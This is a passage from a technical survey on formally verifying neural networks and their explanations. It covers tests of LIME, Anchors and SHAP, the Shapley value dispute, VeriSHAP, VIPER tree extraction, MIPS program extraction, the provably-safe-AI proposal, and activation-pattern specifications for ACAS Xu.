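| Lending | 4,414 | 24.0 / 0.4 / 75.6 | 3.0 / 0.0 / 97.0 | 17.0 / 2.5 / 80.5 |
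| Recidivism | 3,696 | 94.1 / 4.6 / 1.3 | 99.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 | 85.9 / 7.9 / 6.2 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 778 | 71.9 / 20.6 / 7.5 | 84.4 / 1.7 / 13.9 | 60.4 / 27.8 / 11.8 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 85.3 / 14.6 / 0.1 | 99.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | 63.0 / 37.0 / 0.0 |

On four of the five datasets, most explanations from every method were incorrect. The rules from Anchors were often too short, averaging 2.2 features on German credit, where minimal sufficient explanations averaged 9.0. Lending was easier because one or two features usually determined the prediction.

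This test is stricter than the standard Anchors is meant to meet, since a rule that holds for 99% of inputs still counts as incorrect. Ignatiev also describes a 2019 study by Narodytska and colleagues that measured how often the rules fail. They took rules that Anchors had estimated to be about 99% reliable for binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. They then checked the rules with a model counter, a program that estimates how many inputs satisfy a set of constraints. In the neighbourhood of the original input, the rules' estimated reliability was 81% on the adult income dataset, 92% on lending and 80% on recidivism. Over the whole feature space, it was 67%, 87% and 75%. These figures are not proofs, because the counts could in theory be off by as much as 80%, although the counter is usually much more accurate.

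The whole feature space also contains combinations that never occur, such as a husband who has never married. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) describes a test that used rules extracted from data to exclude impossible inputs, which removed some of the counterexamples. In most cases, more than 80% of SHAP's explanations were then sufficient, compared with more than 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The vast majority of the sufficient explanations still contained unnecessary features. The 2019 results therefore probably overstate how often the tools are wrong about realistic inputs, but the 2022 results depend on the extracted rules, which may not hold for future inputs.

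### The dispute over Shapley values

Some errors in these tests could come from SHAP's sampling, but exact Shapley values can also be misleading. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) shows this with a classifier that has four features, each 0 or 1. The classifier outputs 1 if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and outputs 0 otherwise.

At the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Changing x1 has no effect while the other features are 0, but changing any one of the others makes the output 1. The only minimal sufficient explanation is {x2, x3, x4}, so x1 is irrelevant to this prediction, though it matters for other inputs. The Shapley values come from the average change in v when a feature is fixed first, second, third or fourth:

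| Place in the order | Change from fixing x1 | Change from fixing x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | +0.188 | +0.063 |
| Second | +0.250 | +0.042 |
| Third | +0.250 | −0.083 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.500 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.172 | −0.120 |

By symmetry, x3 and x4 have the same score as x2, so the irrelevant feature, x1, has the largest score in magnitude. All of that score comes from orders in which other features are still free when x1 is fixed. In those cases, setting x1 to 0 makes an output of 1 more likely.

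A feature that matters can also get a score of zero. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x2 = 1 and −0.5 if x2 = 0. At (1, 1), fixing x1 guarantees the output. But fixing x1 raises the average output by 0.25 if done before fixing x2 and lowers it by 0.25 if done after. Its Shapley value, the average of the two, is therefore 0, while x2's is 0.25. The same researchers later built a continuous model with this defect, so the defect is not limited to models whose outputs jump.

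Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Across all pairs of a function and an input in their data, this happened about 10% of the time, and an irrelevant feature had the single largest score in only 0.16% of pairs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the counterexamples to functions with any number of variables. These results do not show how common the problem is in trained networks.

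Marques-Silva and Huang concluded that the use of Shapley values in explainability is fundamentally flawed. A year later, Létoffé and colleagues attributed the problem to the value function instead. That is more convincing, because the Shapley values in these examples correctly divide up the difference between the model's output and its average output, which is 0 − 3/16 in the four-feature example. Someone who knew only that x1 = 0 would be right to raise their estimate of the output. The mistake is to treat x1's Shapley value as a measure of whether changing x1 could change this prediction.

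Their main repair sets v(S) to 1 if S is a sufficient explanation and to 0 otherwise. In the four-feature example, x1 then scores 0 and the others score 1/3 each. They prove that under this definition a feature scores 0 exactly when it is irrelevant.

They also propose a faster repair, in which v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same. It works with the existing SHAP tool and adds almost no computation. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 4 to 15 inputs per tree, and the repaired version never did. But this repair doesn't help with the four-feature classifier. That classifier has only two possible outputs, so the probability of staying at 0 is one minus the average output, and the scores only change sign.

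The main repair requires much more computation because any score that is zero only for irrelevant features also reveals which features are relevant, and determining that is NP-hard even for very simple classifiers (*Shapley Revisited*, 2025). *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes nuSHAP, a tool that avoids this computation on complex models by treating a set as sufficient if no input in a sample contradicts it. The guarantee then doesn't cover inputs outside the sample.

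On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, the five top-ranked features from nuSHAP and SHAP averaged 0.84 for a decision tree on iris flowers and 0 for a convolutional network on handwritten digits. The paper describes the results as showing essentially no correlation, but that is true only of the digits.

### Bounding exact SHAP values

A user who wants ordinary SHAP scores still needs to know how accurate they are. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriSHAP, a program that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a neural network's exact Shapley values. It uses branch-and-bound, but splits the sets of features instead of the network's units.

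Each branch contains all the sets that include certain features and exclude certain others, with the remaining features undecided. VeriSHAP lets each undecided feature take any value between its original value and its value in a background sample. This turns the branch into a box of inputs, so standard bound propagation can limit how much fixing a given feature changes v anywhere in the branch. The program multiplies these limits by the branch's share of the Shapley average and adds up the results. If a branch includes r of the s features decided so far, its share is

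1 / ((s + 1) · C(s, r))

where C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. When the bounds are too wide, the program splits a branch by deciding another feature.

In the two-input network at (0.8, 0.2), fixing x1 adds between 0 and 0.2 to v, depending on whether x2 is also fixed, so the initial bounds on x1's Shapley value are 0 and 0.2. Splitting on whether x2 is fixed gives two branches with a share of 1/2 each. Fixing x1 adds exactly 0 in one branch and 0.2 in the other, so both bounds become 0.1. With n features, the program might have to split until every branch holds a single set of fixed features, but it can stop early wherever the network behaves linearly.

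Boetius and colleagues tested VeriSHAP on small, fully connected networks, with a limit of 600 seconds per input. The table shows the median time over ten inputs to compute every Shapley value to within 10% of the network's output, to within 1%, and exactly.

| Dataset | Features | ReLU units | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | 8 | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
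| Mushrooms | 22 | 8 | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | 192 | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Cars | 25 | 64 | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | 16 | 37 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 64 | 49 s | 322 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | 64 | 269 s | not reached | not reached |
| Sonar | 60 | 64 | 13 s | not reached | not reached |

A standard program that checks every set took 9 seconds on German credit but ran out of memory on all the larger problems in the table. The 10% bounds are less informative when there are many features. If the 60 sonar features shared the output equally, each would score 1.7% of it, so an error of up to 10% could leave the sign of most scores unknown.

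VeriSHAP could not reach 10% on three other datasets, including one with 28 features where the network had only 16 units. On the mushroom data, its running time grew only in proportion to network size, up to 32,768 units. The mushroom networks probably had similar decision boundaries, so they may have been about equally hard to split into nearly linear pieces.

The program also handled a convolutional digit classifier, with each image divided into 64 blocks of pixels. It found the exact scores for one image in 34 seconds, even though there are more than 10¹⁹ sets of blocks. The bounds showed that v was the same for many of these sets. One likely reason is that unfixed blocks were set to zero, which is normally black, and much of a digit image is already black.

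These bounds are proven for the full network at one input, relative to the chosen background data. They don't resolve the dispute over what SHAP measures, since the exact score of x1 in the four-feature classifier is still 0.172. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge the criticism and do not defend SHAP's foundations. Their exact values are useful for testing faster estimators, and they found that the recent estimator LeverageSHAP was more accurate than the popular KernelSHAP.

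### Unproved attributions as search hints

A verifier can use an unproven attribution to order its tests, much as VeriX already does with a rough sensitivity score. If the verifier is sound, every order gives a sufficient explanation, so a misleading attribution can waste time or produce a larger explanation, but it can't make the proof wrong.

Ignatiev and colleagues used the same idea to repair incorrect explanations. Their program first tries to remove the features that LIME or Anchors left out, then the ones they chose, so the result tends to stay close to the original explanation. For the pit viper, it kept "no milk" and "no fins" and replaced the other two conditions. Repairs averaged 0.1 to 0.4 seconds for four of the datasets and 8.3 seconds for German credit. The researchers did not time the program without an original explanation to start from, so it is unclear whether having one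 saves time.

Starting from the original explanation can save many queries if that explanation is sufficient. If it contains three of 21 features, one query proves that they are sufficient and three more reduce them to a minimal set, while starting from all 21 features would take 21 queries. On the German credit dataset, however, only 0.3% of the rules from Anchors were sufficient, compared with 37% of SHAP's explanations.

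VeriSHAP uses hints from gradients, rather than from LIME or SHAP, to choose which feature to split on. It calculates bounds on how strongly each feature could affect the result. Boetius and colleagues compared this with splitting in a fixed order, using one input per dataset. The hints cut the time needed to get within 10% from 132 to 52 seconds on the car data and from 25 to 16 seconds on mushrooms. On steel plates and sonar, VeriSHAP reached 10% bounds in 87 and 13 seconds with the hints, while the fixed order had not reached them after 400 seconds.

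The hints sometimes increased the running time, from 111 to 133 seconds on credit default and from 289 to 314 seconds for exact values on the car data. A more thorough method, which tries every possible split before choosing one, timed out on four of the six datasets, so a hint also has to be quick to compute.

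## Verifying a decision tree or program extracted from a network

LIME fits a simple model, or surrogate, to a network near one input. A surrogate can also approximate a network across all the inputs the network is likely to receive. If the surrogate is a small decision tree or program, a verifier may be able to prove properties of it that would be much harder to prove of the network. Darrah, Taylor and Skias planned something similar for their flight network, but their rules often disagreed with the network. Later surrogates match their networks much more closely, but a proof about a surrogate still doesn't establish that the network has the same property.

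### Training a tree to imitate a controller

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) studies controllers, which read the state of a system at each time step and choose an action. Reinforcement learning trains a neural controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The paper's algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network. Each branching point compares one number in the state with a threshold, and each leaf names an action.

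VIPER builds on an older method, DAGGER. In each round, it runs the current tree, looks up the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reached, adds these examples to the data and trains a new tree. After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. It runs the tree because the tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits, and recordings of the network's own runs would contain no examples of what to do there.

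Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why the number of matching actions is a poor measure of an imitation. A reward of T points is in a side passage just before the left end, and the best controller walks left and turns into the passage. An imitation that always walks left matches this controller at every step but one, yet earns nothing. One that always walks right disagrees with the controller almost everywhere, but reaches a reward at the right end that is less than one point below T.

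VIPER therefore gives each state s a weight for how much a mistake there could cost:

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state s by V(s) − min_a Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network would collect from s onwards and Q(s, a) is the total if it took action a first and then behaved as usual. Suppose the network would collect 20 points from a certain state. If the worst action would reduce this to 0, the weight is 20. If the worst action would only reduce it to 19, the weight is 1. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so a state with weight 20 appears 20 times as often as one with weight 1. The weight is based on the worst possible action, which may not be the mistake the tree would make.

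The weights make the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with 769 nodes (branching points and leaves), while DAGGER needed 7,967. Bastani and colleagues also prove a limit on how much reward a weighted imitation can lose, but the proof requires convexity, a condition that tree training doesn't meet, so the method is a heuristic for trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

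### Proofs for Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues could not prove that the tree wins at Atari Pong, because they had no mathematical model of the game. They wrote a simpler version in which a ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle 8 units long moves along the bottom. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The controller loses if the ball reaches the bottom and misses the paddle.

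Each leaf of the tree assigns a single action to a box of states. With the action fixed, the next state is a linear function of the current one, except at bounces, which divide the states into a few more regions. The tree and the game together are therefore piecewise linear, and Z3, a general-purpose constraint solver, can analyze them.

A solver can't check an endless game step by step, so the researchers proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies again from the new position, so the controller never loses. For the proof, they encoded the state at each step as variables, with constraints linking each state to the next, and used Z3 to search for a starting state from which the ball failed to return.

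The network averaged the maximum score over 50 test games, and the extracted tree also played perfectly. But Z3 found a starting state near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. A perfect test score is consistent with a rare failure like this one. If the games are independent, 50 wins in a row only rule out, at 95% confidence, a loss rate above about 6%.

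The researchers could fix the problem either by adding a branch at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in the faulty region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. Z3 proved that the controller never loses with either change. The first repair was possible because a person could find the faulty region in the tree and override the action there without retraining.

| System | Tree | What the solver established | Time |
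|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 nodes | Never loses, after either repair | Under 5 s |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | Pole stays up for ten steps | 1.5 s |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 3 nodes | Returns to upright from nearby states | 3.9 s |
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Local robustness at five states | Under 2.9 s per state |

The cart-pole results are weaker. In this standard control problem, a cart must move to keep the pole on top of it upright. The tree for moving right has one branching point and two leaves, and it scored as well as the network. But the proof covers only the first ten time steps, and it replaces the real equations of motion with a linear approximation that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Cart-pole also has nothing like the returning ball to extend the proof to later steps.

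Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that a decision tree for balancing a pole was stable, meaning that the pole settles back to upright after a small disturbance. The network and the tree extracted from it both had perfect scores, which only required keeping the pole from falling, but neither was stable. The researchers then trained another tree to imitate a conventional control algorithm instead of a neural network, and proved that tree stable for a polynomial approximation of the physics.

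For Atari Pong, they proved only local robustness, which needs no model of the game. They compared the verification time with that of Reluplex, an early verifier, on a separate network that used the same seven-number description of the game. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the five states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. Current verifiers would probably do much better.

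### Turning small networks into Python

A program can contain loops and arithmetic, so it can describe some behaviour much more compactly than a tree. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, present MIPS, which extracts Python programs from recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates after each item:

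hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state and yᵢ is the output.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that learns a task perfectly. It then rewrites the weights in a simpler form, since many different sets of weights compute the same function. Next, it collects the hidden states from many examples and looks for a pattern. For a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four tight clusters, which is the number of values that two bits can take. MIPS labelled each cluster with two bits, made a table of how the labels change with each input, and searched for the shortest formulas that reproduce the table. If s and t are the current bits of the two numbers and c is the carry, the formulas are:

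- output bit = 1 if an odd number of c, s and t are 1
- next carry = 1 if c + s + t > 1

These are the rules for adding by hand in base two. For other tasks the hidden states form a regular grid, and MIPS converts them to whole numbers instead of bits.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. For comparison, Michaud and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, examples of each task and three attempts to write a program. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30 tasks and failed 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. The comparison is weak evidence about current language models, but it shows that MIPS did not solve only the tasks that are easiest to guess from examples.

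The success rate covers only networks that had learned their tasks, because the researchers dropped every task on which training fell short of 100% accuracy. Even so, MIPS failed on addition in every base from 3 to 7. In some failures, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries in the table, so no simple formula fitted it. MIPS also failed on tasks such as finding the most common number so far, where the network used continuous quantities instead of a limited set of states.

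The programs can also be odd to read. The one for a running total starts at 884, subtracts each new number, and outputs 884 minus the result. A verifier could easily check that this is correct, but a person has to work out that the 884s cancel.

Michaud and colleagues verified one program, the binary adder. They translated it by hand into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and added the intermediate claims the verifier needed. Dafny proved that the program gives the same answer as ordinary ten-bit addition for every pair of inputs. The theorem covers only inputs of exactly ten bits, although the paper describes it as a proof for any binary numbers.

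There are 2²⁰ such pairs, or about a million, so a computer could run the original network on all of them. That would check the network itself, while the Dafny proof is about a translation of a program extracted from it. Extraction becomes more useful with longer inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ pairs of 64-bit numbers, far too many to test, but the same two formulas still describe the addition.

### The proposal to replace powerful networks with verified code

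MIPS was a small test of a much more ambitious plan. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose deploying powerful AI only as software with a proof that it meets its specification. They expect that this software generally won't be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms during training. AI tools would then extract them through mechanistic interpretability, or a language model would write equivalent code directly. People would keep control of the specification, AI would write the code and the proof, and a simple trusted program would check the proof. Secure hardware would run only software that has such a proof.

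The plan works only if verified code can do what the networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that the advantage of neural networks is in learning. Training can improve a network's weights through many small adjustments, while a search for a good program has to jump between separate candidates. Once training has found an algorithm, they see no reason why ordinary software should run it any worse.

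The binary adder fits this argument, but it is a simple algorithm that people already knew. A language model's abilities may depend on an enormous number of learned facts and exceptions as well as on compact algorithms. A program that reproduced all those abilities might be as large as the network and no easier to verify. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, and therefore expects some networks to stay in use, along with their risks.

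Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a network with a few billion weights is far too large for verifiers. Tegmark and Omohundro largely agree, which is why they want to extract code. Extraction doesn't help with another of the talk's objections, about the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that DNA synthesis machines should require a proof of safety before they operate. Hatfield-Dodds replies that biologists know far too little about how DNA affects the body for anyone to prove that a sequence is harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a later position paper that Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, makes the model of the world a separate component of the proof. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the model matches reality.

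Tegmark and Omohundro's plan partly answers the objection that networks will stay in use. An AI system that nobody understands could still be required to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and a checker could verify the proof without trusting the system. This would require a specification of safe actions but no surrogate.

They also argue that proof is unavoidable. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some way to violate it must exist, and a powerful enough AI may find it. This is true of a precisely described machine, but the shortest proof might be far too long for anyone to find, so a system could be safe without anyone being able to prove it.

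AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs since 2023, as Tegmark and Omohundro predicted. Methods for extracting programs from networks are less developed. Tegmark and Omohundro had asked for automated mechanistic interpretability, and MIPS provides it for networks whose hidden states contain at most 81 numbers. UT Southwestern has announced another method, deep distilling, which extracts rules from the weights of a specially structured network. Researchers are also working on converting networks into logical formulas for verification, and the 2026 workshop LogicNN included talks on this.

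### How much agreement can testing establish?

A result about a surrogate may not apply to the network, as toy Pong illustrates. Bastani and colleagues report that the counterexample they found for the tree did not occur with the original network. The two controllers must therefore act differently at some point in that game, despite their perfect scores. The researchers add that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples. The repaired tree provably never loses, but there is still no proof about the network.

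Testing can bound how often a surrogate and a network disagree. Suppose they choose the same action in 10,000 independently sampled states. If the true disagreement rate is p, the chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − p)^10,000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003, so we can say with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most about 0.0003 for states sampled in the same way.

A rate of 0.0003 sounds small, but a controller makes many decisions. Over a run of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one disagreement is

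1 − (1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Successive states in a real run are not independent, but this can't raise the chance of a disagreement much. If each step has a 0.0003 chance of a disagreement, the chance of at least one in 1,000 steps is at most 30%, however the steps depend on each other. To bring the chance for a 1,000-step run below 1%, a tester would need about 300,000 samples without a disagreement, and to bring it below one in a million, about 3 billion.

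Where the samples come from matters more than whether they are independent. Samples from the network's own runs give a fair estimate of when the tree and the network will first disagree, because until then both take the same actions and visit the same states. After that, the tree may enter states that the network never visits, and the samples provide no evidence about those states. The estimate also fails if, in practice, the system starts from unusual states or an opponent chooses the starting states.

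### Using the surrogate instead of the network

Deploying the surrogate is the surest way to make a proof about it apply to the system in use. Bastani and colleagues intend their trees to be used this way, and the trees matched the network's score in Pong and cart-pole. They didn't verify their tree for a simulated running robot, which grew to 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

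A tree also needs inputs that can be meaningfully compared with thresholds. The network that VIPER imitated in Atari Pong took screen images as input, while the tree used seven numbers extracted from them, such as the position of the ball. If another network has to estimate these numbers from camera images, the proof holds only when the estimates are right. Bastani and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable because most verification tasks need a model defined on such quantities anyway.

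*Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving* (Beyene and Sahu, 2022) has the same problem with a more realistic system, a simulated car whose network uses a front-facing camera. Beyene and Sahu extracted between 1,382 and 12,414 rules for each of four traffic scenarios, and a solver took between 123 and 2,575 seconds to analyse them for collisions. But the rules predict the car's speed from the positions, speeds and directions of the vehicles, not from the camera image. The paper doesn't report how often the rules match the network or explain whether a result of "sat" or "unsat" means that the car is safe, so it provides little evidence about either the rules or the network.

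Large surrogates are also hard to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticises VIPER because a person can't work through a deep tree to see why it chose an action. A solver can still verify such a tree, but finding and repairing a fault by hand, as in toy Pong, would be harder.

### Proving a bound on the difference

If the network has to stay in use, a proof that its outputs are close to the surrogate's can show that a property of the surrogate also holds for the network. Suppose a verifier proves that the outputs of the network and the surrogate never differ by more than d. If the surrogate meets a requirement with a margin of at least d, the network meets it too.

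The two-input network from the first section has a simple surrogate, 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.25, which is within 0.25 of the network's output everywhere on the unit square. When x2 is at least 0.6, the surrogate is at least 1.15, so the network's output is at least 0.9. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the answer is positive. The answer is also always positive when x2 is at least 0.3, but the error bound is too loose to prove it, because the surrogate can be as low as 0.7, which guarantees only an output of at least 0.45. A close surrogate is most useful for inputs far from the decision boundary.

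In a control loop, differences between the surrogate and the network can accumulate. If they differ by 0.01 at each step, and the system enlarges any deviation by 10% per step, the two runs can be 4.4 apart after 40 steps. A proof about a long run therefore needs either a very close surrogate or a system that corrects deviations.

A tree that chooses between a few actions has to match the network exactly. A verifier could check each leaf separately by trying to prove that the network chooses that leaf's action everywhere in the leaf's box, much as Thrun did with his rules. A 31-node tree has 16 leaves, so this would take 16 queries. If all of them succeeded, the 40-step proof for the tree would also apply to the network. At least one query would have failed for the original toy Pong tree, since the tree and the network played the losing game differently. Small mismatches are likely in general,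 because the tree's boundaries run parallel to the axes and the network's usually don't.

The binary adder is a more promising case. It has four clusters of hidden states and four possible pairs of input bits, so there are 16 transitions. A researcher could draw a small region around each cluster and use a verifier to prove that each transition takes every state in a region into the correct next region. If the starting state was in the correct region and each region also gave the right output, the network would match the program on inputs of any length. Michaud and colleagues tested their programs on examples rather than proving them correct. For language models, researchers have proved bounds on how far a replacement for some of the layers can depart from the original (described in a later section).

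### Training a network that is easier to explain

A surrogate is unnecessary if the network itself has a simple enough structure. A neural additive model uses a separate small network for each input feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The constant β is part of the model. In a two-class classifier, the answer is positive if the total is at least 0. Each small network has only one input, so a user can plot its output as a curve.

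In an additive model, the effects of changing several features add up. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, use this structure to find the smallest sufficient explanation of a prediction. VeriX and similar programs find only a minimal explanation, because finding the smallest one can take too many queries when features interact.

For a positive prediction, the program must compute how far each feature's contribution can fall when the feature changes by at most ε. Suppose the total is 1.0, and four features can reduce it by 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The first three can all vary, because together they reduce the total by only 0.9, so the explanation contains only the fourth. If the program let the fourth feature vary first, none of the others could vary as well, and the explanation would contain the other three. Letting features vary in order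 of increasing effect always gives the smallest explanation.

Bassan and colleagues find this order by using a verifier to check whether a feature's contribution can fall below a given value, and narrowing the range for each feature until the ranges no longer overlap. The queries for different features can run in parallel, and each involves only one of the small networks. They then use binary search to find the point in the order where freeing another feature could change the prediction. This takes about five queries for 30 features, instead of 30 with the standard deletion algorithm.

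The table compares their method with the deletion algorithm on three datasets. The deletion algorithm tested features either in a fixed order or in an order based on the model's sensitivity to each one. Each entry gives the average number of features in an explanation and the average time.

| Dataset | Additive method | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion, by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 in 36 s | 16.6 in 635 s | 16.3 in 637 s |
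| Credit | 3.8 in 133 s | 12.4 in 474 s | 3.8 in 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 in 318 s | 15.6 in 146 s | 9.5 in 250 s |

The new method was much faster on the first two datasets but slower on the third, where sorting the features apparently took more time than the shorter search saved. On the credit data, the sensitivity order already gave explanations of almost the same size.

The experiments also show why a readable model still needs a verifier. People usually interpret additive models by sampling each curve and looking at the plot. When Bassan and colleagues replaced each verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples, their program finished in 5 to 7 seconds, but the verifier confirmed only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on the home-loan data. They attribute the failures to peaks and dips that the samples missed.

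These proofs are about the model that makes the predictions, so they don't depend on how closely a surrogate matches it. Like VeriX's proofs, they cover only a small region around one input and don't show that the prediction is correct.

In an additive model, the effect of one feature can't depend on another. In the two-input network, raising x1 from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output when x2 is 0 but increases it by 1 when x2 is 1. An additive model's output must change by the same amount in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 at one of the four corners of the square. The surrogate 0.5x1 + 1.5x2 + 0.25 is additive and its error never exceeds 0.25, so it has the smallest maximum error possible for an additive model of this network.

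## Using neuron activation patterns as specifications

Most of the proofs described so far cover a small box around one known input, and new inputs rarely fall inside such a box. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the distances between images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Any two images of the same digit differed in at least one pixel by well over 0.05, the largest perturbation radius in the 2021 verification competition. Proofs at that radius around every training image would therefore cover none of the test images. A larger radius doesn't help much, because the box soon includes images that the network misclassifies. A change of 0.2 per pixel was enough to make the network classify one training image of a 1 as an 8, and some test images of a 1 were much further than that from every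 training image.

A specification can instead define the set of inputs by which units they activate in the network. Two images of a 1 can differ in many pixels and still activate many of the same units, so an activation pattern can cover a larger and more irregular region than a box.

### Learning a rule and trying to prove it

Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a method for finding such patterns, which later became a tool called Prophecy. It produces rules of the form

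σ(x) implies P(f(x))

Here σ is a pattern that fixes some units as on or off and ignores the rest, and P is a condition on the output, such as a particular predicted class.

The method first runs the network on many inputs and records which units in one layer are on and whether the output meets P. It then trains a decision tree on these records. Each branching point tests one unit, so each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. The method drops any pattern that a recorded input contradicts and ranks the rest by support, the number of recorded inputs that fit them. A verifier then searches for an input that fits the pattern but violates P. If it finds one, the method fixes the states of more units, starting with those that were in the same state for every supporting input. If the pattern still fails, the method fixes the whole layer to match a single input, and if that fails too, it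 discards the pattern.

Fixing whether a ReLU unit is on or off makes verification easier. A unit with total input s and output z satisfies z = s and s ≥ 0 when it is on, and z = 0 and s ≤ 0 when it is off. These constraints are linear, so the verifier no longer has to split on that unit. If n units are undecided, a pattern that fixes k of them reduces the number of combinations from 2ⁿ to at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. If it fixes all of them, the network is a single linear function on the region, and linear programming can settle the query efficiently. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking rules for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete in general, which makes it about as hard as other verification queries.

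Fixing more units also shrinks the region. Gopinath and colleagues list 22 patterns for a small digit classifier that fix all the units up to some point in the network, and half of these patterns fitted at most 19 of the 60,000 training images. Patterns that fix only units in one later layer cover many more inputs, but the verifier must handle all the undecided units in the earlier layers.

### A rule for the two-input network

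In the two-input network from the first section, the second unit is off when x1 ≤ x2, and in that half of the square y = x1 + x2 + 0.5. An input is positive when y is at least 0.8, which is true of 95.5% of that half. If 20 random sample inputs have the second unit off, there is a 40% chance that all of them are positive. In that case, the method would produce the rule "if the second unit is off, the answer is positive".

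Since y is linear on this half, its minimum is at one of the corners, (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), where y is 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 respectively. The verifier returns the lowest, (0, 0), as a counterexample. Requiring the first unit to be on excludes (0, 0) but not (0, 0.2), which is also a counterexample, with y = 0.7. With both units now fixed, the method has no further conditions to add, so it discards the rule.

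*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a newer version of the tool that can also compare a unit's output with a threshold. This version could express the rule "if the second unit is off and the first unit's output is at least 0.3, the answer is positive". The rule is true because y is then the first unit's output plus 0.5. It covers 57% of the positive inputs.

### Splitting hard proofs about ACAS Xu

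Gopinath and colleagues applied the 2019 method to one of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. The network has six layers of 50 ReLU units and chooses between "clear of conflict" and four turns. Using 384,221 inputs, they learned patterns for all the layers in under five minutes. One fifth-layer pattern for "clear of conflict" fitted about 109,000 inputs. The verifier Reluplex could prove that the pattern guarantees this output only after they strengthened it to fix 48 of the layer's 50 units. They don't report how many inputs fit the strengthened pattern.

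This pattern served as an intermediate step in proving properties from earlier verification work. To prove that every input in a region A gets an output in B, it is enough to prove that every input in A fits the pattern σ, and that every input that fits σ gets an output in B. The first proof needs only the part of the network up to the fifth layer.

| Property | Direct proof | Sample inputs in A that fit σ | Proof using patterns |
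|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 minutes | 195 of 195 | 7 minutes |
| 2 | Not finished after 12 hours | 5,276 of 7,618 | 1 hour, then up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
| 3 | About 5 hours | 256 of 441 | 6 minutes, then up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

For properties 2 and 3, many inputs in A did not fit the pattern, so the researchers divided A into cases. For the sample inputs that did fit, they recorded the state of every unit up to the fifth layer and proved the property separately for each combination of states. They then found boxes inside the regions they had covered, cut the rest of A into pieces and checked each piece. The cases cover all of A, so the original property holds whether or not people can interpret the pattern.

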